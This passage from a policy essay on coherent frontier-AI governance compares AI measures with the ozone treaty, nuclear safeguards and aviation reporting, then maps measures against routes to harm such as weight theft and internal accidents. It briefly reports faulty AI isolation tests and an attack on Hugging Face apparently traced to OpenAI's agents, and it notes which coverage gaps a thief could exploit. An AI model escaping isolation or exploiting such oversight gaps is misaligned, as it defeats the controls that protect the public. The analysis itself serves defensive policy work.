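The value of outside evaluators will depend on who chooses them, what they may see and whether they can publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic's existing rules for outside reviewers are a reasonable model. They bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company, require the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the company's choice of reviewer, and let reviewers publish criticism as long as they protect confidential details. But they guarantee a full review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model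 and leaves out important information. Even with good access, an evaluator with no power to stop a test would still have to persuade the company to stop it, or alert someone who could.

Sharing information about incidents is easier, but the companies' commitments are weak. Google "aims" to tell governments if a model at a critical level poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety, and "may" consider telling other organisations. The first of Anthropic's faulty tests took place in April, but the public didn't hear of them until after the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic knew about the breaches before the attack, an earlier warning might have led OpenAI to check its own isolation. An exchange limited to AI developers would have left out Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

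On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company can leave if an auditor finds that it has broken its promises. Neither Microsoft, where Suleyman works, nor any Chinese developer signed.

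The accord could still discourage companies from leaving, because one that quit after a bad audit would have to explain itself to customers, investors and the White House. State laws that require audits or incident reports are a useful backstop because they would still apply to a company that left.

### Would competition law allow a joint pause?

A company that fears falling behind would prefer its rivals to pause when it does. But competition law restricts agreements among rivals, and a promise by several companies not to release new products looks a lot like a cartel. This objection applies most strongly to Amodei's second proposal, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress.

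Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was too dangerous. Informal approval from a president may not help either. In 1940, the court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme on the grounds that officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

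Narrower agreements carry much less antitrust risk. A common standard for isolating dangerous tests would leave companies free to compete on price, quality and release dates. In 2014, the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise problems. That should cover many incident warnings, though not discussions of when to launch a model. Anthropic's conditional promises also carry less risk than a joint pause, because it made them without any agreement with other companies.

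If the companies do need to pause together, Congress could exempt a specific safety agreement or require the pause by law. Under a legal requirement, the companies would not have to negotiate with one another, and none could avoid the pause by withdrawing from an agreement.

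## What makes measures reinforce one another?

A law requiring AI companies to pause together would need inspectors to find out which companies had stopped, and penalties for those that hadn't. Inspectors could only object to violations if there were no penalties, and the penalties would fall mainly on companies that reported their own violations if nobody inspected the rest. The ozone treaty, nuclear export rules and air accident investigations all combine measures that depend on one another in this way. None has worked perfectly, but each has worked well enough to suggest what a coherent set of AI measures would need.

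### Why countries joined the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol first required industrialised countries to freeze and then cut their production and use of CFCs, the gases then used in most refrigerators, and halons, which put out fires. A country outside the treaty could have profited by making CFCs for everyone else, so the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains this restriction as a way to stop factories from moving. Members may still trade with a non-member if they find that it complies anyway, according to WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*.

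Developing countries had done less of the damage to the ozone layer and had less money to repair it. The Montreal Protocol gave them later deadlines, and in 1990 its members set up the Multilateral Fund, initially with $240 million, to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals.

Suppose switching costs a country C, the Fund offers it a grant F, and it would lose T if nobody traded with it. If members account for a share m of that trade, joining pays when:

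F + mT > C

Let C be $50 million and T be $40 million. When members account for half of the trade, staying out costs the country $20 million, so it needs a grant of just over $30 million to join. When they account for 90%, staying out costs $36 million, so it needs just over $14 million. The trade ban alone would never persuade this country to join, and a fund alone would have to pay the whole $50 million. When the two are combined, each grant that brings in a new member raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries, which reduces the next grant needed.

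By 2009, every country had ratified the treaty; the Multilateral Fund puts the number at 197. By 2025 the Fund had approved about $4.49 billion, and its *Pioneering environmental change* counts 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries by June 2026. The Fund credits this work with phasing out 510,094 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by their harm to ozone. That is about $8,800 a tonne, though some of the money went to work on HFCs, which the tonnage leaves out. Worldwide, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to a 2022 scientific assessment cited in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

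The treaty's design was only part of the reason it succeeded. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were available or in development. A country that gave up CFCs could still run its refrigerators, but one that gave up an advanced AI model might have no comparable substitute.

### Russia misses a deadline

Members also had to update the treaty as the science changed. Three expert panels report on the ozone layer, the effects of its depletion and substitutes, and members can respond in two ways. An *amendment* can add new chemicals but binds only the countries that ratify it. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) explains that an *adjustment*, which tightens the schedule for chemicals already listed, becomes binding automatically. The panels would have much less influence if every change to the schedule needed approval from national parliaments.

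Russia had not ratified the amendments of 1992, but the adjustments from the same meeting still required it to stop making CFCs and some other chemicals by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 it told the other members that it couldn't meet that deadline. It had complied until then mainly because its economic collapse had reduced factory output. It wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports.

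Under the treaty's non-compliance procedure, a country can report itself, or another member or the secretariat can raise the case. A committee of ten countries looks for a friendly solution and makes recommendations to the full membership, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights. The committee treated Russia's statement as a self-report, although Russia hadn't called it one. A working group from one of the expert panels made some of the data-collection visits, which attracted less attention than visits from the committee would have. The working group's chair expected Russia to be up to four years late without financial help.

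In December 1995, over Russia's objections, the members restricted its exports and recommended funding for it in the same decision. The money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which could fund former Soviet countries that the Multilateral Fund could not. Its first grant was $8.6 million, for a project meant to eliminate about a tenth of Russia's CFC use. The GEF approved the second round of funding on condition that Russia answer the committee's questions satisfactorily.

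The committee had no money, and the GEF had no authority to judge whether Russia was complying. The members linked the two, which gave Russia a reason to answer questions and the GEF a way to decide when to pay. Werksman expected the funding to matter more than the export limits, which were worded so vaguely that it was unclear whether they banned anything. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, close to the date it had requested.

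### What governments didn't report

The procedure depends heavily on figures from governments, which may be wrong. Atmospheric measurements can reveal production that factories don't report, because some of the gas leaks into the air. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned gases, were rising even though countries reported almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

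The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025) says the case exposed a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. The treaty's funders have since put more money into measurement. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee* reports $9.25 million for three pilot projects on regional monitoring and $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running.

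Monitoring can't close a gap in the treaty itself. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Instead, their use as raw materials rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to research reported by Down To Earth. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% had escaped (2.63 × 7.2). At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

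### Inspection as the price of a reactor

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992, its members have agreed to supply reactors, nuclear fuel and similar goods to countries without recognised nuclear weapons only if those countries accept comprehensive safeguards. These safeguards allow the IAEA to inspect all of a country's nuclear material, including any the country produced itself.

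Inspections need to be comprehensive because, if inspectors checked only imported goods, a country could run its power stations on imported uranium and save its own for bombs. The IAEA can't force a country to let inspectors in, and exporters can't easily see what happens to a reactor after delivery. By making comprehensive inspections a condition of supply, exporters give countries a reason to admit inspectors, and the inspectors can tell exporters if something is missing.

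A safeguards condition on nuclear exports is only as effective as the inspections. Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards but was still able to run a secret weapons programme before 1991 because inspectors mostly checked the sites it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but the suppliers have not made it a condition for all nuclear exports. The safeguards condition also did little to stop the Khan network, which bought parts through countries outside the suppliers' group.

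In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring comprehensive safeguards as a condition of nuclear exports. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Supporters could fairly say that inspectors would see more Indian reactors than before, and that India was never going to accept comprehensive safeguards. Critics replied that India had gained access to nuclear trade without meeting the condition, and that imported fuel would leave it more of its own uranium for weapons.

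After the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for comprehensive safeguards, China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, which hasn't accepted such safeguards either. China argued that a deal from before it joined the group covered the reactors. It might have done this anyway, but the exemption made it harder for the other members to object.

### From a near miss to a binding order

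On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response to such problems. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and passes on warnings. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The FAA pays for the system but doesn't run it, because pilots are more likely to confess to an agency that can't suspend their licences. The shredder licensing office could have avoided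 its conflict with the inspectors in the same way.

After an aircraft accident, a body separate from the regulator investigates. Under international rules, the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board makes recommendations but can't enforce them. The Federal Aviation Administration must answer each one within 90 days, and may refuse to act on it. If it agrees that an aircraft is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly that aircraft without the correction. Regulators in other countries usually adopt the directive too.

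Even a complete chain can produce a weak correction. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA issued a directive that told pilots how to respond to the fault but left the faulty software in place. In December, the FAA estimated that the unfixed design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The people who could ground the aircraft had the information but misjudged what to do with it.

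### Eight requirements

These successes and failures suggest eight requirements for measures that reinforce one another. AI governance already meets some of them in part.

| Requirement | Example | What it would mean for AI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible definitions | One list of ozone-depleting chemicals | Laws agree on which models and incidents count | Partly in law: California and New York share a threshold |
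| One measure as a condition of another | Inspection before nuclear exports | No chips for data centres that don't check their customers | In US export law since November |
| Information that reaches whoever can act | Warnings from pilots' reports | Hospitals hear about a stolen model before an attack | Reports to governments in law; most warnings voluntary |
| Agreed triggers | Fixed dates for ending CFC production | The same test result makes any company stop | Voluntary, and each company sets its own |
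| Compatible timing | Grants before deadlines | An old rule stays until its replacement works | In California law for incident reports |
| A named owner for each boundary | The FAA's duty to answer the NTSB | One regulator answers for a model and the products built on it | Proposed by the European Commission in 2025 for companies that make both |
| Independent checks | Air measurements alongside official figures | Auditors who don't rely on the developer's data | Audits in Illinois law; embedded evaluators promised |
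| Regular revision | Automatic adjustments | Thresholds change as training methods improve | In EU law; California officials can only recommend changes |

Definitions can be compatible without being identical. Every model above California's threshold is also above the EU's lower one, so a company can keep one list of models for Europe and mark those that California also covers. California's law and the FRONTIER Act also define a large developer differently, but neither definition falls entirely within the other. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call intentional overlap and consistency between rules "regulatory interoperability". Early agreement on definitions is one of four lessons they draw from other industries, including telecommunications and nanotechnology.

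A condition on access to something works only if people want that thing. AI companies badly want chips, so governments could attach further conditions to them, such as an independent safety audit. The November rule covers who uses the chips but not how safely those users train models. A condition can also weaken a system if it leads one check to replace another. If a chip seller stops making its own enquiries because the data centre has a certificate, a single false certificate is enough to get past both checks.

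Even a threshold that looks strict can come too late if the measure it triggers takes a long time to put in place. Suppose a company promises better protection against theft once its model passes a certain test, but the protection takes six months to install. If the test gives two months' warning before the protection is needed, the company must stop for four months or continue without it. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model would help, but the act is still a bill.

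California exempts companies that follow a federal reporting rule from its own reporting duty. The state duty stays in force until a federal rule replaces it, so there is no gap between the two. American gene synthesis policy had no similar arrangement to prevent a gap.

A body responsible for the boundary between two measures has to answer for what happens there. The FAA can reject a recommendation from the NTSB, but it must reply. An AI regulator could have the same duty when an outside tester reports a dangerous model. No international body has that duty for AI.

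The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold unless the European Parliament or member governments block the change. This procedure resembles the ozone treaty's adjustments. A California agency must review the definitions in the state's law every year, but the legislature has to approve any change.

### Do combinations of policies work better?

Three partial successes can't show how often coordinated measures fail, but climate policy offers a larger sample. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022.

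The researchers used machine learning to look for sudden falls in carbon dioxide emissions compared with similar countries, separately for buildings, electricity, industry and transport. They accounted for population, economic growth and weather, then looked for policies that governments had introduced or tightened within two years of each fall.

They found 69 large falls, averaging 19.4%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. About 70% of those 63 coincided with two or more policies. Most kinds of policy also had larger effects in combination. In the buildings sector, for instance, bans and phase-outs coincided with falls of about 32% as part of a mix but 13% alone. Taxes were the exception, doing about as well or better alone. Schwarz, one of the researchers, said in a presentation that the result supported mixes, "but NOT by the shotgun principle".

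The matches in time are weaker evidence than they look. If the 1,500 policies had been spread evenly over the countries, sectors and years, about 84% of randomly chosen dates would have had a policy within two years on either side, and about 55% would have had at least two. The figures for the actual falls in emissions were only somewhat higher, at 91% and 64%. This is a rough check, because governments often introduce policies in batches. The weakness in the timing evidence doesn't affect the comparison of effect sizes, but Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge that one policy might produce most of a mix's effect while another reduces it. They also started from large falls, so their results can't show how many mixes achieved nothing.

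The method also misses gradual effects. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London called the study the most sophisticated to date but said it left out thousands of smaller efforts that often reinforce one another. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics objected that it overlooked Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which created five-year carbon budgets. That omission matters for coherence because such a law works mainly by making other policies fit together.

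In a later study, *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026) examined 3,917 policies in 43 countries and found that countries with a narrower range of policy types cut emissions faster relative to the size of their economies. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it seems to point the other way, because a useful combination doesn't need every type of policy. A government could combine a carbon tax with wind farm subsidies and still have a specialised national portfolio.

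Arvanitopoulos and colleagues also found that climate policies were associated with faster emission reductions in countries that had long-term targets or a dedicated energy or climate ministry. This is consistent with the argument for agreeing on goals and naming who is responsible for them, but governments that care about the climate are more likely both to set up a ministry and to enforce their policies.

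It is unclear how much of the climate evidence applies to containing a technology. Countries measure their emissions every year, but nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. Cutting emissions by 20% achieves about a fifth of what eliminating them would, while blocking 20% of attempts to start a pandemic may achieve very little. Smugglers and hackers also study the controls they face to find ways around them, unlike the power stations that climate policy regulates. The climate evidence suggests that some measures need others to work well, but it doesn't show which AI measures a government should combine.

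### Who would control a joined-up system?

A containment system without gaps might leave people no way to escape its mistakes. Suleyman wants containment to work "on every level at which the technology operates", with measures that include licensing. He and Bhaskar acknowledge in their book that attempts to contain technology could lead to oppressive surveillance.

Suppose 10,000 honest laboratories order DNA, and each of three suppliers independently and wrongly rejects 1% of them. If the suppliers work separately, almost every rejected laboratory can buy from another supplier, because the chance that all three reject the same laboratory is one in a million. If the suppliers share a blacklist and each can add names to it, about 297 honest laboratories can't buy DNA anywhere (10,000 × (1 − 0.99³)). The blacklist stops criminals from trying one supplier after another, but it also means that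 one supplier's mistake shuts a laboratory out of all three. Laboratories would need a quick way to appeal to somebody who could remove a name from every supplier's list at once.

People can also use a joined-up system for their own purposes. When the ozone treaty's members discussed Russia, some developing countries wanted to stop Russian exports to the developing world. Werksman notes that these countries competed with Russia in that market. A government that controls access to chips could similarly use a safety condition to help its own companies or punish a critic.

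Measures can work together without one body running them all. In US aviation, NASA collects pilots' reports, the NTSB investigates accidents, and the FAA issues orders. The IAEA inspects reactors but doesn't sell them. Each body passes on only what the next one needs, so none holds all the information and all the powers. An AI regulator could ask a data centre to prove that it checks large customers, without the regulator itself collecting everything those customers compute. This arrangement is also less brittle than a central body.

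Separation between agencies has limits. NASA, the NTSB and the FAA are all part of the federal government, so pilots still depend on laws and habits that keep their names confidential. Passing a case between offices also takes time, which matters more during a cyberattack than in a long investigation.

Dividing oversight among several agencies protects the public best when the dangerous activity happens in a few large places. The American rule on renting advanced chips starts at hundreds of them, so it affects few individuals. If an ordinary computer could one day run a model capable of designing a pandemic, enforcing a ban would require monitoring how millions of people used their computers, and sharing that work among agencies would not make it much less intrusive.

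## How can anyone test whether a set of measures is coherent?

A country could meet most of the requirements for reinforcement on paper and still leave a frontier AI model badly protected. Its government can look for weaknesses by comparing its rules with the routes to harm, which takes little enough effort to repeat whenever a rule changes. It can also watch how people behave in an exercise or after a real incident, which takes more effort but may expose faults that nobody wrote down.

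The comparison on paper has five steps:

1. List the routes to harm before looking at the measures, because people who start from their rules tend to list only the dangers those rules address.
2. Rate how well each measure covers each route when it works as intended.
3. Find what the measures share, such as an evaluator, a threshold or a source of data.
4. Rate the routes again with each shared part broken.
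5. Look for measures that weaken one another or push people from one route to another.

### Six measures against five routes

Suppose a government worries about five routes to harm. Somebody could steal a model's weights, or the developer could publish them for anyone to download (open release). Customers could misuse the model, or it could cause an accident while the developer uses it internally. Finally, somebody could build an equally dangerous model where the country's rules don't apply.

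The government has six measures:

- *Weight security:* developers must protect weights from theft.
- *Release test:* an outside evaluator tests each new model, and the government can block its release.
- *Customer checks:* developers find out who their customers are and refuse dangerous requests.
- *Annual audit:* an outside evaluator inspects each developer's safety work.
- *Incident reports:* developers must tell the government about serious incidents.
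- *Chip licences:* exporters need permission to sell advanced chips abroad.

In the table, "full" means the measure would stop most of the harm by that route, and "partial" means it would stop or reveal some of it. The ratings are illustrative.

| Route to harm | Weight security | Release test | Customer checks | Annual audit | Incident reports | Chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Full | None | None | Partial | Partial | None |
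| Open release | None | Full | None | None | None | None |
| Misuse by customers | None | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | None |
| Accident during internal use | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Development beyond the rules | None | None | None | None | None | Partial |

The release test does not address internal accidents, because developers can use a model before they release it. Customer checks also do not cover open release, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters.

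A careful reader could dispute several of these ratings, so two people should rate the table separately. If they agreed on 24 of the 30 cells, their agreement would be 80%, but two people who placed these same marks at random would agree on about 48%, because 19 of the cells are marked "none". The six cells they disagreed on would deserve more attention than the percentage.

### What the measures share

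Every route has some coverage, and four measures apply to customers. But the measures may share weaknesses. Suppose the same company carries out the release test and the annual audit. Weight security, the release test, the audit and incident reports apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Customer checks, the audit and incident reports depend on the developer's own logs.

The next table gives the best coverage left on each route when one of these shared parts fails.

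| Route to harm | Everything works | The evaluator misses the danger | The model is below the threshold | The developer's logs are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Open release | Full | None | None | Full |
| Misuse by customers | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Accident during internal use | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Development beyond the rules | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

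None of the three measures against theft would protect a dangerous model just below the threshold, even though theft had seemed well covered.

The release test also creates two conflicts. Outsiders need access to the model to test it, which gives thieves another place to steal it from. A developer that expects its model to fail the test also has a reason to keep using it internally, where the country's coverage is poor. Customer checks cause displacement too, because a customer turned away by one developer can download an open model from abroad.

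### Choosing the next measure

Five of the ratings in the columns for failures are "none". The government could compare proposals by how many of the five each would remove.

| Proposal | "None" ratings removed |
|---|---|
| A second round of customer checks | 0 |
| A different company for the annual audit | 0 |
| A second, independent evaluator for the release test | 1 |
| A monitor of internal use that keeps its own logs, for models of any size | 2 |
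| Extending the four threshold rules to every developer that spends heavily on AI | 3 |

Using a different auditor wouldn't help with open release, which the audit doesn't cover, though it seems a sensible response to relying on one evaluator. The most useful proposal changes which developers four existing measures apply to, rather than adding a new measure, but a small developer with an efficient training method could still escape them.

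A weakness of this count is that it treats all five cells as equally important and ignores development beyond the rules, where coverage is partial throughout. If a model from abroad could start a pandemic, partial coverage may be far from enough. The government might reasonably work on that route first because of the size of the harm, but that wouldn't mean the other routes were safe.

### Why counting rules misleads

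Counting a country's rules is quicker than building these tables, but much less informative. Only two of the imaginary country's six measures apply to a model just below the threshold. Faveri and colleagues cite counts of more than 600 voluntary AI governance programmes and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, but readers can learn very little about coverage from these counts either. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which proposes a taxonomy of AI laws, warns that blurred definitions of "AI regulation" create a false sense of safety.

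Looking for the same words in different documents is not a reliable test of coherence. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. They found eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), preventing harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

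The counts alone don't show that any document contained all five principles, even though they look like a consensus on them. Adding up the documents that lacked each principle gives 112 omissions (11 + 16 + 24 + 24 + 37), enough for each of the 84 documents to have lacked at least one.

The documents also used the same words to mean different things. Jobin and colleagues found differences in how the principles were interpreted, why they mattered, whom or what they applied to, and how to put them into practice. Transparency, for instance, could mean that developers should disclose source code, how they used data, a system's limitations or their investments in AI. Responsibility could fall on developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry, and the documents differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

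Some of the proposed measures also conflicted with each other. Larger and more diverse datasets might make a system less biased, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. A guideline would get credit for both fairness and privacy on a checklist, and the conflict would not show.

These guidelines are older than today's frontier AI laws and were mostly voluntary, so the counts are out of date. The problem with matching words remains, since Google and Meta use "critical" differently.

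### What maps of the rules can show

*Decoding AI Governance*, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, offers drafts of three better tools. The *stack* sorts instruments into layers by how abstract they are, from international declarations at the top to technical standards at the bottom. The *map* sets these layers against topics such as transparency and safety. *Anchors and hooks* trace the links between instruments. An anchor is an instrument that others build on, and a hook extends an anchor into another layer or topic.

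A map like this can reveal that a topic has plenty of laws but few technical standards, or that several bodies are writing the same standard. It can also save companies work. Participants at a forum in April 2026 suggested mapping national rules against widely used frameworks, so that a company could see where complying with one largely satisfied another (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Brookings Institution).

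Participants also warned that a static map soon becomes misleading, because the landscape can change within a week. They added that an instrument may not do in practice what it was intended to do; an institute set up to look for future risks, for example, may drift into enforcement. They also noted that the label "anchor" stops being useful if it is applied to too many instruments.

A more basic limit is that the map's columns are topics rather than routes to harm. The safety cell could contain twenty standards, none of which deals with stolen weights. An empty cell isn't necessarily a gap either, because a good law may not need a technical standard.

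Research on regulatory interoperability is about a different question, whether companies can work under several countries' rules without needless friction. Faveri and colleagues compare this to the standard shipping container. Countries can have different speed limits and drive on different sides of the road, as long as the containers they require fit each other's ships and lorries. Similarly, AI laws could use the same form for incident reports but set different deadlines. But compatible rules can still have the same gap, as California's and New York's frontier laws probably do for thefts that injure nobody.

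### Watching institutions over time

A map records the rules at one moment, while Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring international AI bodies continuously to find out whether they were organising themselves or simply failing to cope. They suggested tracking three things:

- *Conflict:* how far the bodies' principles, rules and other outputs contradict or undermine one another.
- *Coordination:* whether the bodies take steps to complement one another, for example through joint projects or liaison staff.
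- *Catalyst:* whether the bodies fill gaps on their own initiative. In 2020, the gaps included cyberwarfare using AI.

They proposed three methods. Surveys would ask officials and experts where they saw problems. Network analysis would examine, for instance, which bodies cite one another and which are central. Language-processing software would compare documents and flag contradictions.

Each method misses different problems, so there is good reason to use all three. Software should easily detect two laws with contradictory rules on keeping records, but it would probably have missed the conflict over HFC-23, which depended on the price of credits. A survey of people who knew the chemical industry might have revealed it. Citations are ambiguous because two bodies may cite each other when they disagree.

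The scheme sets no level of conflict at which governments should conclude that fragmentation has failed. Without a threshold agreed in advance, supporters of a central body could treat any conflict as proof that they were right, while opponents could always ask for another year of monitoring.

### Testing behaviour before a crisis

In a joint exercise, people from different organisations respond to an invented crisis while others watch what they do. This can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, even if both have excellent written plans.

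RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes one such test. RAND, an American research organisation, ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. Players, who included former federal officials, acted as US policymakers. In the scenario, China ran a coordinated influence campaign that exploited anger about AI safety and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

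The players struggled to identify who was responsible quickly enough to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were hard to tell apart. The games also exposed critical gaps between federal and state government. Local officials might face an attack first, without clear communication from federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems under attack. The United States and its allies lacked ways to identify an attacker and respond together. RAND recommended naming clear leads for campaigns that cross jurisdictions.

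These findings are useful, but they come from players' judgements about an invented crisis. All seven games used the same scenario, so a mistake in it could have affected every game. A finding that recurred in different scenarios would be more convincing. RAND has covered five other scenarios in a separate *Infinite Potential* report on 26 games about loss of control.

A game that goes well is weaker evidence than one that goes badly. If a fault appears in one run out of five on average, there is still about a 21% chance (0.8⁷) that it won't appear in any of seven runs.

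What an exercise can test also depends on who plays. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. Officials like these may have to handle a real crisis, but an exercise for one country's cabinet can't test whether another country would respond if contacted.

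In June 2024, CISA held a four-hour exercise with government and industry about an attack on an AI system. More than 50 experts worked through how they would share information, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* adds that a second exercise followed and that lessons from both would go into a playbook for working together on incidents.

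AI companies also rehearse for crises, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which cites Axios. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through different scenarios. Rehearsing is sensible, but a company practising alone can't find out what a regulator or a hospital would do.

A stricter exercise could use the theft from Plinth, the imaginary developer. The organisers would tell only Plinth's engineers that the weights had been stolen, then time how long a hospital took to receive a warning it could use. If the warning had to pass through five offices, and each had an independent 90% chance of passing it on the same day, it would reach the hospital that day only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

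Organisations could find some faults without an exercise by exchanging their plans. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that they share both the triggers for action and how they would decide what to do. Plinth might plan to report a theft and wait for instructions, while the regulator might plan to wait for Plinth's assessment. Anyone who read both plans would quickly see that each organisation would be waiting for the other. Mengesha argues that organisations invest too little in this sort of preparation because each bears the cost of its own work while everyone shares the benefits.

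### Learning from real incidents

A real incident tests the same connections under unplanned conditions. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes a formal report to a government body from the ongoing sharing of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A review of coherence needs to cover both, because other developers don't learn what to fix from a report that goes only to one regulator.

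After an incident, reviewers should compare what happened with the coverage table. If model weights leave a company whose security was rated "full", either the company broke the rule or the rating was wrong. Reviewers should also establish who knew what and when. After the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, they could ask whether anyone had information that would have helped OpenAI prevent it.

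### Results that would count against a set of measures

Stronger evidence that a set of measures is incoherent would come from failures in how the measures interact. A single failure doesn't prove incoherence, since a guard can fall asleep under any set of measures. Overlapping rules and different definitions don't prove it either.

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Two evaluators each miss 100 of 1,000 planted dangers, and 60 of the misses are the same | A shared weakness, since independent evaluators would share about 10 |
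| Incident reports fall after fines rise, but auditors find as many incidents as before | A conflict between fines and reporting |
| One developer turns away suspicious customers, and they reappear at another | Displacement |
| Two agencies each wait for the other during an exercise | A gap between their duties |
| A company follows every rule and still causes harm by a route on the list | A gap in coverage |

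Comparing companies' reports with audits can also show how many incidents both have missed. Suppose companies report 30 incidents, auditors find 40, and 10 appear on both lists. The auditors found a third of the reported incidents. If they also found a third of the unreported ones, there were about 120 incidents in total (30 × 40 ÷ 10). But auditors who rely on the companies' logs will mostly find incidents the companies had already recorded, so the two lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

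### Who could carry out the tests?

Developers have the best access to their own systems, but they have an interest in a good result and can't see one another's customers. An embedded evaluator is more independent but may see only one company. A regulator can demand records from several companies, though it would be judging rules it wrote or enforces.

Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's Chief Executives Board, which coordinates UN agencies, could review the results of international monitoring. Both know the institutions well, but neither can inspect developers. The OECD also wrote one of the main sets of AI principles, and the board is made up of the heads of organisations it would review.

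Outside researchers are freer to criticise but often have to work from public documents. Their funding can also matter. Microsoft jointly published the mapping toolkit, and Google's charitable arm paid for the report by Faveri and colleagues. These ties don't discredit either publication, but companies are more likely to notice a duplicate duty than a missing one.

Within one country, the best reviewer would probably be a body that reports to the legislature and runs none of the measures, such as a national audit office. It would need technical staff and the power to demand records from developers as well as agencies. No reviewer has comparable access across countries, so governments would have to complete their own tables and compare them.

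They might hesitate to do so, because a thief could also use an accurate table to choose which developers to rob. The reviewer could give the details to the people able to close each gap, set them a deadline, and publish the full finding once the gap is closed or the deadline passes. If nobody could close a gap quickly, publication might have to wait, but the legislature should at least know that the gap exists.
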